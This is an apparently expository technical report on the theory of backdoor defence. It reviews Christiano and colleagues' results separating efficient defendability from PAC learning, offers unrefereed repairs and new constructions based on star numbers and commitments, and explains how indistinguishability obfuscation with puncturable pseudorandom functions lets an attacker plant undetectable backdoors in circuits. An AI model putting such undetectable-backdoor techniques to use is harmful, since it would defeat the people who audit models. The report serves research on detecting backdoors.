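The other half of the proof uses the uniform distribution and counts hypotheses. An algorithm that runs for 1.5^n steps can write down at most 1.5^n bits, so it can output at most about 2^(1.5^n) different hypotheses. By Hoeffding's inequality again, the chance that a given hypothesis matches a table of 2^n coin flips on at least three quarters of its entries is at most exp(−2^(n−3)). For n = 100, there are about 2 to the power 4 × 10^17 hypotheses, and each has a chance of at most exp(−1.6 × 10^29), so it is almost certain that none of them has an error of 1/4 or less.

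This argument treats each hypothesis as a fixed function independent of the oracle, but in the oracle model a hypothesis can also call the oracle. The hypothesis "query the oracle at K followed by x" has zero error and takes little more than n bits to write down. A correct proof therefore has to show that the learner can't find K.

The paper does not prove this, but it is not hard to prove. Suppose K is chosen at random. Until the learner queries a string that begins with K, the labels it sees are coin flips that carry no information about K, so T queries hit such a string with probability at most T/2^n. The same bound applies to the queries that the hypothesis makes on a new input. If neither the learner nor the hypothesis queries such a string, and the input is not one of the learner's examples, the prediction is right exactly half the time. When the learner and its hypothesis each run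 for at most 1.5^n steps, the expected accuracy is at most ½ + 2 · 0.75^n. For n = 100, the excess over ½ is less than one in a trillion, whereas a PAC learner with error and failure probability of 1/4 each would need an average accuracy of at least 9/16. This rules out any single program, on average over oracles. Because there are only countably many programs, a standard argument then shows that for almost every oracle none of them learns the class.

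### A fixed table instead of an oracle

Christiano and colleagues carry the result over to ordinary computation by making the random choices in advance. Nearly every oracle works, so for each n at least one table with 2^n rows and 2^n columns works. They fix such a table for each n and define f_K(x) as the entry in row K and column x. The defender still accepts everything. Hypotheses no longer have access to the random values, so the original counting argument against learners now holds unchanged. The result needs no cryptographic assumption.

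The functions in this class cannot be evaluated quickly. For n = 100 the table has 2^200 entries, or about 10^60, which is too many for any program of reasonable size to contain. No fast program can compute f_K(x) another way, because with K filled in it would be a short hypothesis with zero error, and the counting argument rules out every short hypothesis.

Learning therefore fails for an uninteresting reason. No fast program comes close to any function in the class, so a learner has nothing it could output. The conjecture requires a class whose members do have fast programs, but ones a learner can't find. The authors expect that replacing the table with a pseudorandom function would give such a class.

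### The attacker chooses the distribution last

The defence half of the proof also has a gap. It fixes D first and then bounds the chance that two of the random functions are within ε of each other under D, but in the game the attacker chooses D already knowing all the functions. The functions for any two keys agree on about half of all inputs, and if D is uniform over those inputs, the distance between the functions is zero. So every pair is close under some distribution, which the proof was supposed to exclude.

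A union bound over distributions would not close the gap. D could be uniform over any of roughly 2^(2^n) sets of inputs, but the bound on the failure probability for each set is only about exp(−δ/ε), with δ/ε polynomial in n. Christiano and colleagues kept the argument in the version they published at a theory conference in 2025. The argument is sound for any D fixed before the functions are drawn at random. ARC calls letting the attacker choose D a worst-case assumption, but efficient defendability requires it.

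The theorem itself still holds. In the example with two keys, the trigger also comes from D, so the functions always agree on it and the backdoor is not valid. To make it valid for some triggers, the attacker must put probability on inputs where f and f* disagree, and the rules cap that probability at ε. Each backdoored function therefore works only for triggers with total probability at most ε. To push the defender's failure probability above δ, the attacker needs more than 2δ/ε different backdoored functions, all close to the same f under the same D. A correct proof has to show that the random class never contains that many.

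### Counting the triggers an attacker can use

The repair below is original to this report, and no referee has checked it. It uses the *star number* of a class, the largest t for which the class contains classifiers f, f₁, ..., fₜ and there are inputs x₁, ..., xₜ such that each fᵢ differs from f on xᵢ but agrees with f on the other t − 1 inputs.

The class of indicator functions on n-bit strings has star number 2^n − 1. A star of this size has the indicator of some string a at its centre. For any other string b, the indicator of b differs from the centre only at a and b. Among the 2^n − 1 strings other than a, the two functions therefore differ only at b, so those strings are the inputs of the star.

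The first step is to show that a small star number leaves the attacker with few usable triggers. Fix D and f, and call an input *exposed* if the class contains a valid backdoored version of f for it. The probability of drawing an exposed input is τ. For each exposed input x, choose one valid variant g_x. Then:

1. Draw m = 1/ε inputs from D (assume that 1/ε is a whole number).
2. Count the draws that are exposed and whose variant agrees with f on all the other draws.
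3. The counted draws and their variants form a star around f, so the count never exceeds the star number s.
4. Each draw is exposed with probability τ. Its variant then agrees with f on the other m − 1 draws with probability at least (1 − ε)^(m−1), which is more than 1/e. The expected count is therefore at least mτ/e.

An average cannot exceed the maximum, so mτ/e ≤ s, which means that

τ ≤ e·s·ε.

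The constant e is unnecessary. Hanneke and Yang (2014) named the star number in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, which studies learners that see many unlabelled inputs and choose which labels to request. An older measure in that field, the *disagreement coefficient*, is based on the probability of the inputs where at least one member of the class within distance r of f disagrees with f. The coefficient is the largest ratio of this probability to r, over all r above some threshold r₀. Hanneke and Yang proved that its worst value, over all D and f, is exactly the smaller of s and 1/r₀. When r = ε, the inputs where such a disagreement occurs are the exposed ones, so τ ≤ s·ε.

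The proof is by induction on the number of inputs with nonzero probability under D. If there are more than s of them, they can't all belong to one star, so one can be dropped, or its probability moved to another, without lowering the ratio. Once at most s inputs remain, only those with probability at most r can count, so their total probability is at most s·r. The bound is the best possible, because if D is uniform over the s inputs of a star around f, and ε = 1/s, every trigger allows a valid backdoor.

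Always accepting therefore fails with probability at most sε/2, and it efficiently defends a class exactly when the star number is at most polynomial in n. A small VC dimension isn't enough, because Hanneke and Yang show that the star number is at least the VC dimension but isn't bounded above by any function of it. For example, indicators have VC dimension 1, but a defender who always accepts loses half of all rounds under the uniform distribution because the attacker nearly always has a valid move.

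The second step is to show that the random class has a small star number. A star of size t is made up of a central key, t other keys and t inputs, so there are at most 2^(n+2nt) candidates. For a candidate to be a star, each of the t variants must differ from f on its own input and match f on the other t − 1. That fixes t² independent coin flips, so the probability is 2^(−t²). With t = 2n + 1, the expected number of stars is at most

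2^(n + 2n(2n+1) − (2n+1)²) = 2^(−n−1).

Every larger star contains one of size 2n + 1, so the star number is at most 2n except with probability 2^(−n−1). This calculation does not involve D, so the bound holds no matter when the attacker chooses D.

Together, the two steps show that always accepting fails with probability at most nε. It reaches confidence 1 − δ against every distribution whenever ε ≤ δ/n, so the class meets the definition of efficient defendability with p(n, 1/δ) = n/δ. For n = 100 and δ = 0.01, the tolerance is 0.0001, twice the value in the earlier example for a fixed distribution. (Theorem 5.3 also promises that the share of bad oracles is below 2^(−n^c) for any constant c, up to a constant factor. Allowing the star number to be a higher power of n achieves this, at the cost of a smaller tolerance.)

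For n = 100, always accepting fails with probability at most 100ε, and even a defender with unlimited time couldn't do much better. The random class almost certainly shatters any given set of 93 inputs, because its 2^100 members far outnumber the 2^93 possible labellings. The attack behind Theorem 4.1 then implies that, when ε is small, every detection strategy fails with probability at least 46ε against some attacker.

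A small star number also helps a learner that can choose which labels to see. By Hanneke and Yang's bounds, such a learner with unlimited computing time needs at most on the order of 2n·log(1/η) labels to reach error η on the random class. As with pseudorandom functions, the difficulty is the time it takes to find the right key.

### Backdoors that come with a label

In Christiano and colleagues' example, the defender wins only because the attacker has no valid move, which they call unsatisfying. They therefore extend it to a class in which the attacker always has a valid move under the uniform distribution. Each member of the new class is one of the random functions with its value at a single input set by hand. Its description consists of the key K, the special-cased input a, and the value y at that input.

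Suppose D is uniform and the attacker has chosen the function described by (K, a, y). After receiving the trigger x*, the attacker keeps the key K, moves the special case from a to x*, and flips the function's original value at x*. The new function differs from the old one at x* and possibly at a, where it now takes the ordinary random value. Because the two functions differ on at most two inputs, the new one is valid for any ε of at least 2/2^n.

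The star number is now 2^n, because for each random function and each input, the class contains a variant that differs from the function only on that input. Always accepting no longer works, so the defender instead checks whether its input is the one named in the description, and rejects if it is. The class is still not efficiently PAC learnable, because it contains all the original random functions.

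Under the uniform distribution, this check wrongly rejects a clean function only when the random input is a, which has probability 2^−n. But like the simple rule for indicators, it fails when D puts a lot of weight on a. The paper does not cover this case, but the same sampling step fixes it. The defender accepts if a turns up among ⌈1/δ⌉ inputs drawn from D.

The attacker has two ways to avoid the check. It can remove the existing special case, which helps only if the trigger is a. This is rare, because a valid backdoor requires a to have probability at most ε. The attacker can also switch to a different key and use the special case to hide a disagreement away from the trigger. A special case can hide only one disagreement, so it relaxes only one of the t conditions on each variant in a star. A slightly longer version of the count above then bounds the probability of such triggers by order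 nε. With the sampling step added, the class is efficiently defendable against every distribution.

The defender here can do something that relearning cannot, because it reads the description without trying to predict the function. Christiano and colleagues conclude that the voting defence is not always the best when computing time is limited, but they call the example "somewhat contrived".

Each class is contrived in a different way. Under the uniform distribution, no plain random function is close to another in its class, whereas a neural network is close to many others, because a small change to one weight usually gives a function that differs on few inputs. The special-cased functions do have others close to them, but every description names the input that someone may have altered. A real attacker has no reason to store the trigger in a separate field, and if a description mixed the special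 case into the rest of the computation, the defender could not simply look it up.

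## Do one-way functions suffice to separate defence from learning?

One-way functions probably suffice, but as of December 2026 neither a proof nor a refutation appears to be in print. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that if one-way functions exist, then some polynomially evaluatable representation class over n-bit strings is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable (Conjecture 5.4). They write that adapting their random oracle proof to a pseudorandom function "might not be too challenging". The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results by an unreleased OpenAI model, includes 40 families of results in theoretical computer science, but none has backdoors, PAC learning or one-way functions in its title.

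The conjecture assumes one-way functions because it has to rule out every fast learner, whatever form its hypotheses take. Servedio explains that hardness results this strong rely on cryptographic assumptions, which concern problems that are hard on random instances. Results that assume only something like P ≠ NP typically apply to learners whose hypotheses must have a particular form.

The three classes constructed below are original to this report, and no referee has checked the proofs. If the proofs are correct, the conjecture holds whenever one-way permutations exist, which is a stronger assumption than the existence of one-way functions. One-way functions that resist polynomial-size circuits are enough if the program that evaluates the class may also use a fixed string for each n.

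### Keys that give nearly the same function

The obvious candidate for the conjecture is the class of pseudorandom functions PRF_K, one for each key K. The class is polynomially evaluatable and no fast algorithm can learn it, so the only doubt is whether it is easy to defend.

For the random oracle, always accepting works because the class has a small star number, so few triggers allow a valid backdoor. Pseudorandomness does not guarantee a small star number, because it only ensures that a single function with a randomly chosen key looks random to an observer with limited time. A star involves many functions at once, and the attacker has unlimited time to choose their keys. The simplest version of the problem, given by Christiano and colleagues, is that two different keys may produce very similar functions.

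This happens for every key in the following family. Each key is a pair (K, z), where K is a key for any pseudorandom function PRF and z is an n-bit string. The new function equals PRF_K(x) everywhere except at x = z, where it has the opposite value. It is just as pseudorandom as the original. Flipping one value of a truly random function gives another truly random function, so an observer who could distinguish the new family from random functions could also distinguish the original, by choosing z and flipping the value there.

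Under the uniform distribution, however, the attacker now always has a valid move, as with the special-cased random functions. It shifts the flipped point from z to the trigger, or to any other point if the trigger is z, so a defender who always accepts loses half of all rounds.

A defender could still check whether its input is z, because the key contains z. That may not work for other families. Suppose the keys that begin with n zeros are special, and the rest of each special key describes a member of some unrelated class. A random key is special with probability 2^−n, so no fast algorithm can detect the special keys, and the family is still pseudorandom. But the attacker may choose functions with special keys for both f and f*, so defending the family is at least as hard as defending the class inside it. Under stronger cryptographic assumptions, some polynomially evaluatable classes have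 no efficient defence, and then some pseudorandom functions have none either. Proving the conjecture therefore requires choosing the pseudorandom function carefully or adding something to it.

Only keys that give nearly, but not exactly, the same function matter. An attacker gains nothing by switching between two keys that give exactly the same function, because a valid backdoor has to change the function's value at the trigger.

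### Fixing a key without revealing it

A *commitment scheme* is a cryptographic version of a sealed envelope. To commit to a key K, one picks a random string r and computes c = Com(K; r). The scheme is *perfectly binding* if no c is a commitment to two different keys, so anyone with unlimited time can recover K from c. It is *hiding* if no fast observer can tell a commitment to one key from a commitment to another, even if the observer chose both keys.

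Moni Naor's scheme needs only a pseudorandom generator, a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that looks random. Such generators exist if one-way functions do. Let G stretch n bits to 3n bits. The recipient first sends a random string R of 3n bits. The sender then picks a random seed y and commits to the bit 0 by sending G(y), or to the bit 1 by sending G(y) ⊕ R, where ⊕ adds the strings bit by bit modulo 2. Both messages look random to the recipient.

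A commitment is ambiguous only if R = G(y) ⊕ G(y′) for two seeds y and y′. There are at most 2^(2n) pairs of seeds and 2^(3n) possible strings R, so at most a 2^−n fraction of the strings allow ambiguity. Fixing, for each n, an R that allows no ambiguity makes the scheme perfectly binding and removes the need for a first message. Committing to an n-bit key one bit at a time takes 3n² bits.

With a commitment available, it is easy to build a class for uniformly random inputs. A function's description consists of K and r. Choose the key short enough that c has at most n − 1 bits, and pad c with zeros to exactly that length. Write each input as a first bit followed by a string v of n − 1 bits:

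- If the first bit is 0, the value is the inner product of c and v modulo 2.
- If the first bit is 1, the value is PRF_K(v).

Since c determines K and therefore the whole function, two different functions must have different commitments. The inner products of v with two different strings disagree for exactly half of all v. The functions therefore disagree on at least a quarter of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid move when ε is below ¼.

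A learner can recover c from the first kind of input by solving linear equations, but c is only a commitment to K, and recovering K from it takes too long. On the other half of the inputs, a fast learner does no better than guessing, so its error stays close to ¼. The class is efficiently uniform-defendable but not efficiently uniform-PAC learnable.

This doesn't settle the conjecture, because efficient defendability has to hold for every distribution D. If the attacker chooses a D that puts all its weight on inputs whose first bit is 1, the inner products never matter, and any near-duplicates in the pseudorandom function become a problem again.

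### A mask that rules out stars

To handle every D, the second class changes the pseudorandom function at every input. It adds a *mask*, a fixed public function h_s of the commitment and the input:

f(x) = PRF_K(x) ⊕ h_s(c, x), where c = Com(K; r).

All functions in the class share the string s, called the seed of the mask. It selects h_s from a *k-wise independent* family, meaning that for random s, the values of h_s at any k distinct inputs are independent fair coin flips. Polynomials of degree below k over a finite field provide such a family. The seed lists the polynomial's k coefficients, and evaluation takes time polynomial in k and the input length.

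The mask depends on c because a mask computed directly from K could be unsafe. With such a mask, a learner would see PRF_K(x) combined with another function of the same key, and pseudorandomness gives no guarantee about such combinations. Anyone can compute h_s(c, x) from c, so the mask reveals nothing beyond what the commitment c already reveals.

Let ℓ be the length of c, and let t = 2(ℓ + n). We count the possible stars much as we did for the random oracle. Each commitment determines its function, so there are at most 2^(ℓ(t+1) + nt) candidates for the t + 1 functions and t inputs of a star. The functions in a star are distinct, and so are the inputs, so the mask is evaluated at t(t + 1) distinct points. If k is at least t(t + 1), the mask's values at these points are independent coin flips over the choice of s. Adding the fixed values of the pseudorandom function doesn't change that,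 whatever its keys are.

A candidate is again a star with probability 2^(−t²), so the expected number of stars is at most

2^(ℓ(t+1) + nt − t²) = 2^(ℓ − t²/2),

because ℓ + n is t/2. This is far below 1, so for nearly every s the class has no star of size t. Fix one such s for each n. The star number is then below 2(ℓ + n), and always accepting fails with probability at most (ℓ + n)ε, whatever D is. This meets the definition of efficient defendability with p(n, 1/δ) = (ℓ + n)/δ.

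We still have to show that no fast algorithm can learn the class, even when the inputs are uniformly random. A PAC learner with error and failure levels of ¼ would again need an average accuracy of at least 9/16. We run such a learner on a function with random K and r, and change that function in two steps.

The first step is to replace the commitment inside the mask with a commitment to the all-zero key, keeping PRF_K as it is. If this noticeably changed the learner's accuracy, an observer could break the commitment scheme. The observer would pick K, receive a commitment to either K or the all-zero key, and use it to generate labelled examples. They would then run the learner on these examples, test its hypothesis on new ones, and infer from the accuracy which commitment they had received.

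The mask no longer depends on K, so the second step replaces PRF_K with a truly random function. If this noticeably changed the learner's accuracy, the learner could be used to break the pseudorandom function. The labels are now a random function plus a fixed mask, which is still a random function, so the learner can only guess on inputs it hasn't seen. Its original accuracy was therefore close to ½, which contradicts the 9/16. Membership queries would not help, since pseudorandom functions remain secure even when an attacker chooses the inputs.

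### What the mask costs

With Naor's scheme and an n-bit key, ℓ is 3n². For n = 100 that is 30,000 bits, so always accepting reaches 99% confidence only if ε is below about one in three million. For the random oracle class it was one in 10,000. The mask needs k to be about 3.6 billion, and its seed takes up nearly 14 terabytes. All of these numbers are polynomial in n, which is all the conjecture requires. (Taking t = ℓ + n + 1 would also work and would cut the seed to about a quarter of that size.)

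A more serious limitation is that s and R are fixed for each n, with no fast way to compute them. Complexity theorists call such strings *advice*, because a program is given them and doesn't have to compute them, and they depend only on the input length. Christiano and colleagues fix n before they define a representation class, so their definition leaves open whether a single program has to evaluate the class for all n. If that is required, the masked class doesn't qualify as a representation class.

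The advice also makes the assumption stronger. The observers in the proof need s and R too, so the one-way function has to resist both ordinary fast programs and polynomial-size circuits, which may have a different string built in for each n.

The seed s can't be chosen at random when the program runs, because the class has to be the same for everyone. Putting s into each function's description would be worse, since the attacker could then pick a seed for which stars exist. A version without advice would need a fast program that outputs a good seed given only n. It is easy to check a given star, but no fast way is known to confirm that none exists.

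Finally, the defence is as trivial as the one for random oracles. An older separation based on one-way functions suggests how to do better.

### Inputs that carry part of the secret

Blum's *Separating Distribution-Free and Mistake-Bound Learning Models over the Boolean Domain* compares PAC learning with the more demanding *mistake-bound* model, in which an adversary presents inputs one at a time in any order. The learner predicts each label before seeing it and may make only polynomially many mistakes in total.

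The difference between mistake-bound and PAC learning, like that between learning and defence, depends on computing time. Any fast mistake-bound learner can be turned into a fast PAC learner. With unlimited time, the converse also holds for n-bit inputs. The learner lists every function in the class that fits the labels so far and predicts by majority vote, so each mistake eliminates at least half the list. If the functions have R(n)-bit descriptions, the learner makes at most R(n) mistakes. Blum proved that if one-way functions exist, some classes have a fast PAC learner but no fast mistake-bound learner.

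The proof constructs a class from the tree in Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali's pseudorandom function. The root is a secret k-bit string. A pseudorandom generator stretches it to 2k bits, whose halves become the left and right children, and the same step repeats for each child until there are 2^k leaves. The last bit of each leaf is its label.

For each leaf i, the class has one special input x_i. It contains i and, for each left turn on the path from the root to leaf i, the string at the right child. Every leaf to the right of i lies below one of these right children, so anyone who sees x_i can compute all the labels to its right, even those exponentially far away. The labels of leaf i and the leaves to its left still look random. Inputs that are not special have label 0.

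A PAC learner keeps the positive example with the smallest leaf number and uses it to compute the labels of all leaves to its right. It predicts 0 to the left, which is rarely wrong because few positive inputs are likely to lie further left than that example. Blum shows that ln(1/γ)/η examples are enough, the same number as for indicators. In the mistake-bound model, the adversary starts at the last leaf and works backwards, so each new label looks random to the learner, which is wrong about half the time. Membership queries do not help the learner.

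Since Blum's class is efficiently PAC learnable, it is also efficiently defendable, so it can't prove Conjecture 5.4. But it shows that one-way functions can separate two notions that coincide when time is unlimited. It also puts information about the secret into the inputs, a technique that works for backdoors.

### Giving each function its own block of inputs

In the third class, an input has two parts, a string y of ℓ bits and a string u of n bits. A description again consists of K and r, with c = Com(K; r), and the function is

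f(y, u) = PRF_K(u) if y = c, and 0 otherwise.

Each function therefore has its own block of inputs, those that begin with its commitment, and is 0 everywhere else. The class needs no mask, and its input length is ℓ + n, which is polynomial in n.

This class is hard to learn when D is uniform over the function's own block. Every example then gives the learner c and a value of PRF_K, so the two-step argument for the masked class applies again and a fast learner's accuracy stays close to ½. PAC learning allows D to depend on the function in this way. If inputs are instead uniform over all strings, learning is trivial, since the all-zero function is almost always right. The masked class is therefore still useful, because it is hard to learn even on uniform inputs and can be defended under every distribution.

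Because c determines K, two different functions f and f* in the new class have different commitments, so they are never both 1 on the same input. The probability that they disagree is therefore the probability that f is 1 plus the probability that f* is 1. A backdoor is valid only if this sum is at most ε.

The attacker can still have a valid move for every trigger. It can choose D to be uniform over more than 1/ε inputs, each from a different function's block and each mapped to 1 by that function. It then chooses another function as f, which is 0 on all of these inputs. For any trigger, the attacker switches to the function that is 1 there, which changes the value at only one input in D's support. A defender that always accepts loses half of these rounds.

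The defender can instead use almost the same strategy as for indicators. It draws m = ⌈1/δ⌉ inputs from D and rejects if f′(x′) = 1 but f′ is 0 on the whole sample. If a clean function is 1 with probability p, the defender wrongly rejects it with probability p(1 − p)^m, which is less than 1/m ≤ δ for every p.

In the backdoored case, the defender can fail in two ways:

1. The trigger is an input where f was 1 and f* is 0. If any valid backdoor exists, f is 1 with probability at most ε, so this is at most that likely.
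2. The sample contains an input where f* is 1. The probability of this is at most mε.

Together these come to at most (m + 1)ε, which is at most δ when ε ≤ δ²/3, the tolerance that worked for indicators. The class is therefore efficiently defendable against every distribution. The defender only checks whether the block where f′ can be 1 is common enough under D for a clean input to have come from that block, so it never has to predict a value of the pseudorandom function.

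### The one string that remains

The third class still uses one piece of advice, Naor's string R. It has only 3n bits, compared with terabytes for the mask's seed, and almost every string would work. But if someone knew of a bad R, the class could contain two keys with the same commitment and nearly the same function.

R is unnecessary given a *one-way permutation*, which is a one-way function π that maps the n-bit strings one-to-one onto themselves. To commit to a bit b, the committer chooses random strings z and w and publishes π(z), w, and b plus the inner product of z and w, modulo 2. Since π is one-to-one, π(z) determines z and therefore b, so the commitment is perfectly binding. It is hiding because Goldreich and Levin proved that anyone who could predict that inner product noticeably better than by guessing could also invert π.

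If one-way permutations exist, a single program can evaluate the third class for every n, and the class is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable. The permutation only has to resist ordinary fast programs, because the construction no longer uses advice. This is Conjecture 5.4 with a stronger assumption. Chen (2026), in *A Quantum/Classical Example Oracle Separation for Making Things Up*, points out that one-way functions are not known to give one-way permutations, though cryptographers widely believe both exist.

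One-way functions alone would suffice if a fast program could list polynomially many strings R, at least one of them good. One could commit to K separately under every string on the list, and the commitment under a good string would determine K. Standard conjectures in derandomisation, which studies how to replace random choices with fixed ones, imply that such lists exist. But the conjecture as stated allows no further assumption, and there is no known way to produce such a list without one.

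Chen's own result also separates two tasks using a class constructed for the purpose. The tasks are learning a function and *generating* labelled examples, where an algorithm sees examples and must output a program that produces new ones with nearly the same distribution. Sweke and colleagues had conjectured that if a class is hard to learn, its labelled examples are also hard to generate. Chen refutes a version of this conjecture in which every algorithm may query a one-way permutation g.

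Each of Chen's functions has a secret string r of n − 1 bits. An input is a string t of the same length plus one more bit. If that bit is 0, the label is the inner product of t and r modulo 2. If it is 1, the label is the inner product of g⁻¹(t) and r modulo 2. Any good hypothesis must in effect invert g, so no fast learner succeeds. A generator can find r from the first kind of example by solving linear equations. It can then produce examples of the second kind without inverting g, by picking a random string z, computing t = g(z), and labelling t with the inner product of z and r.

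Chen doesn't discuss backdoors, but the class is easy to defend. Every label is the inner product of r with a string that depends only on the input. In a star, these strings must be linearly independent, so the star number is at most n − 1, and a defence that always accepts fails with probability at most (n − 1)ε/2. The class is still not an example for Conjecture 5.4, because computing a label of the second kind requires inverting g. The fixed random table is similar in this respect, but in the third class above, anyone with the description can compute every label quickly.

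Blum's class, Chen's class and the three classes here were each constructed only to separate two definitions. Christiano and colleagues call it a central challenge for further research to find a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable.

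## Which classes cannot be defended efficiently?

Polynomial-size Boolean circuits cannot be defended efficiently under standard cryptographic assumptions. If one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscators exist, no polynomial-time detection strategy for these circuits can beat random guessing by 1/p(n), for any polynomial p, once n is large (Christiano and colleagues, Theorem 5.5). This holds even at ε = 2^−n, where the original and backdoored functions may disagree on only one string.

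With the special-cased random functions, the attacker could flip a single value, but the defender won because each function's description included the altered input. The attack on circuits makes the same kind of change but hides it so that no fast algorithm can find it.

### Hiding how a circuit works

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but its inner workings are hard to understand. Ideally, someone with the rewritten program would learn only what they could learn by running it on inputs of their choice. Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator achieves this for every program. *Obfuscation* (2026), an introduction to the subject, explains the core idea of the proof: anyone who has a program's code can run the program on that code, but someone who sees only its outputs can't.

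Barak and colleagues also began the study of a weaker goal, *indistinguishability obfuscation* (iO). An indistinguishability obfuscator is a fast randomised algorithm that rewrites a circuit while preserving what it computes. If two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no fast observer can tell an obfuscation of one from an obfuscation of the other, even if the observer knows both original circuits.

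The guarantee of indistinguishability obfuscation applies only to circuits that compute the same function. A backdoored function differs from the original at the trigger, so this guarantee alone does not hide the backdoor. The proof therefore also uses a puncturable pseudorandom function.

### A key with one value missing

If a pseudorandom function is *puncturable*, anyone who holds its key K can make a punctured key K{z} for any input z, which gives the correct value everywhere except at z. An efficient algorithm that has only K{z} and z can guess the missing bit PRF_K(z) only negligibly better than chance.

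One-way functions are enough to build a puncturable pseudorandom function. Three groups noticed in 2013 and 2014 that the tree construction of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, which Blum's class uses, is already puncturable. To puncture the key at z, the owner follows the path from the root to the leaf for z and, at each step, records the string of the child not on the path.

For three-bit inputs and z = 010, the punctured key holds the strings at nodes 1, 00 and 011. The string at node 1 generates the four leaves that begin with 1, the string at node 00 generates two more, and 011 is itself a leaf, so the key gives seven of the eight leaves. The string at the remaining leaf, 010, still looks random because the two halves of the generator's output look independent at every step. With 100-bit inputs and a 100-bit key, the punctured key takes up 10,000 bits. *Public Key Encryption with Secure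 Key Leasing* (2023) defines the general version, in which the owner can remove any polynomial number of values and the punctured key grows with that number.

The positions of the nodes listed in the punctured key reveal z. A defender who received K{x*} in readable form would immediately know which input was special, so the attack also needs an obfuscator.

### Building the backdoor

The attack goes like this:

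1. The attacker makes D uniform, picks a random key K, and takes f to be an obfuscation of the circuit that computes PRF_K.
2. Chance draws the trigger x*.
3. The attacker punctures K at x* and builds a circuit that contains K{x*}, the string x* and one stored bit. On input x* the circuit outputs the stored bit, and on any other input it uses the punctured key.
4. The attacker sets the stored bit to 1 − PRF_K(x*) and obfuscates this circuit to get f*.

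The definition of iO applies only to circuits of equal size, so the attacker first pads the plain circuit with useless gates until it is as large as the punctured one. f and f* differ only at x*, so f* is valid for ε = 2^−n.

The attacker can draw f at random for the same reason as in the proof of Theorem 4.1.

### Why the defender can't tell

The defender has to distinguish the clean pair (f, x) from the backdoored pair (f*, x*). Christiano and colleagues connect the two through a third function g, which the attacker never uses. It is an obfuscation of the circuit from step 3 with the correct value PRF_K(x*) as the stored bit, so g computes exactly the same function as f. The chain is

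(f, x) → (f, x*) → (g, x*) → (f*, x*),

and if no fast observer can notice any one of the three changes, none can tell the first pair from the last.

Replacing (f, x) with (f, x*) does not change the distribution. The attacker chooses f before the trigger is drawn at random, so x and x* are both uniformly random strings independent of f. This step requires no cryptographic assumption.

The proof uses iO to replace f with g. The two underlying circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, but one contains the full key and the other contains a punctured key with the missing value put back. The defender also sees x*, the one input that the second circuit treats separately. The obfuscator must therefore be secure even when the observer has side information about the circuits' construction. Formal definitions allow for this, including the one in *How to Copy-Protect Malleable-Puncturable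 Cryptographic Functionalities Under Arbitrary Challenge Distributions* (2025).

The last change, from g to f*, flips the stored bit. The functions now differ, so iO no longer helps, and the proof relies on puncturing instead. Suppose a fast defender could tell (g, x*) from (f*, x*). Then a fast observer with K{x*}, x* and a bit b could build the circuit from step 3 with b as the stored bit, obfuscate it, and hand the result to the defender. If b is PRF_K(x*), the defender receives g, and if b is the opposite bit, it receives f*. Its answer would tell the observer something about the missing value, which is supposed to look like a coin flip. (The observer has to run the obfuscator, so this step needs the obfuscator to be fast.)

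Write α for the largest advantage a fast observer has in the iO step, meaning the difference between its probabilities of accepting in the two cases. Write β for its largest advantage in telling the missing value from a random bit. A random bit equals the flipped value only half the time, so the advantage in telling the true value from the flipped one is at most 2β. The defender's acceptance probabilities in the clean and backdoored cases therefore differ by at most α + 2β, and it wins with probability at most

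½ + α/2 + β.

Both α and β are smaller than any inverse polynomial when n is large.

The attacker could skip the puncturing. A circuit that contains the full key K and flips its output at x* computes the same function as f*. If this circuit and the punctured one are padded to the same size, their obfuscations look the same. Only the proof needs the punctured version, because K is enough to compute the bit that puncturing removes.

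Only the time it takes to recover the key K protects the attacker. A defender with unlimited time would win by trying all 2^n keys, finding one whose function agrees with f′ on nearly all inputs, and comparing the two functions at x′. As Christiano and colleagues point out, a defender who was told K would also win.

### A fast attacker, and small circuits

The game gives the attacker unlimited computing time, but this attack runs in polynomial time, because choosing a key, puncturing it and running the obfuscator all do. Limiting the attacker to polynomial time would therefore not make circuits defendable. The same attack works against every fast defender, so the attacker doesn't need to know the defender's algorithm.

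A polynomial-time algorithm can still take very long to run. *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) estimates that the mainstream iO constructions would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. It also describes diamond iO, a faster design that depends on less tested assumptions and is still infeasible to run.

A stricter size limit, say n³ gates, does not rule out the attack, even though obfuscation makes circuits larger. The attacker can run the whole construction on the first m bits of the input and ignore the others. If obfuscated circuits for m-bit inputs have about m^c gates, then setting m = n^(3/c) keeps them within the limit. The functions now disagree on a 2^−m fraction of inputs, which is still below every inverse polynomial for large n. A defender that runs in time polynomial in n also runs in time polynomial in m, so the proof still applies. A limit on the circuits' depth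 might rule out the attack, because computing and obfuscating a pseudorandom function may take more depth than shallow circuits have.

### Hardness of learning settles nothing

No fast algorithm can defend circuits against backdoors (Theorem 5.5). No fast algorithm can learn them either, because they contain the pseudorandom functions. Fast algorithms can defend every class that they can learn, but the example of circuits shows that being hard to learn does not guarantee that a class has an efficient defense.

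Some other classes are equally hard to learn but do have a defence. These include the fixed random table and, if their proofs are correct, the classes based on a commitment to the key. So the efficiently defendable classes include all the efficiently learnable ones and some others, but not every class, as Christiano and colleagues say.

The classes with commitments and the circuits in the attack can use the same pseudorandom function. Any two functions with different keys in a commitment class differ in a way that the defender can exploit, but every function in the class of circuits has close neighbours, some with descriptions that look just like those of ordinary members.

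Theorem 5.5 also shows that pseudorandomness alone can't guarantee a defence. If the keys that begin with n zeros describe arbitrary circuits, the attack works inside a pseudorandom family.

### How well founded is iO?

The theorem assumes one-way functions separately because iO alone would not be enough. If P = NP, there are no one-way functions, but an efficient obfuscator still exists, since a fast algorithm could replace each circuit with the alphabetically first one of the same size that computes the same function.

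For almost two decades after 2001, every proposed construction of iO depended on new and doubtful assumptions, and many of those turned out to be false. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, built iO from the hardness of four problems that cryptographers had already studied:

- *Learning with errors* (LWE): find a secret vector from random linear equations modulo a prime, when each right-hand side is off by a small amount.
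- *Learning parity with noise* (LPN), also modulo a prime: the same task, except that most equations are exactly right and a few are completely wrong.
- *SXDH*: a version of the Diffie–Hellman problem, in two groups linked by a special map called a pairing.
- A pseudorandom generator in which each output bit depends on a constant number of seed bits and the output has length n^(1+τ) for some τ > 0.

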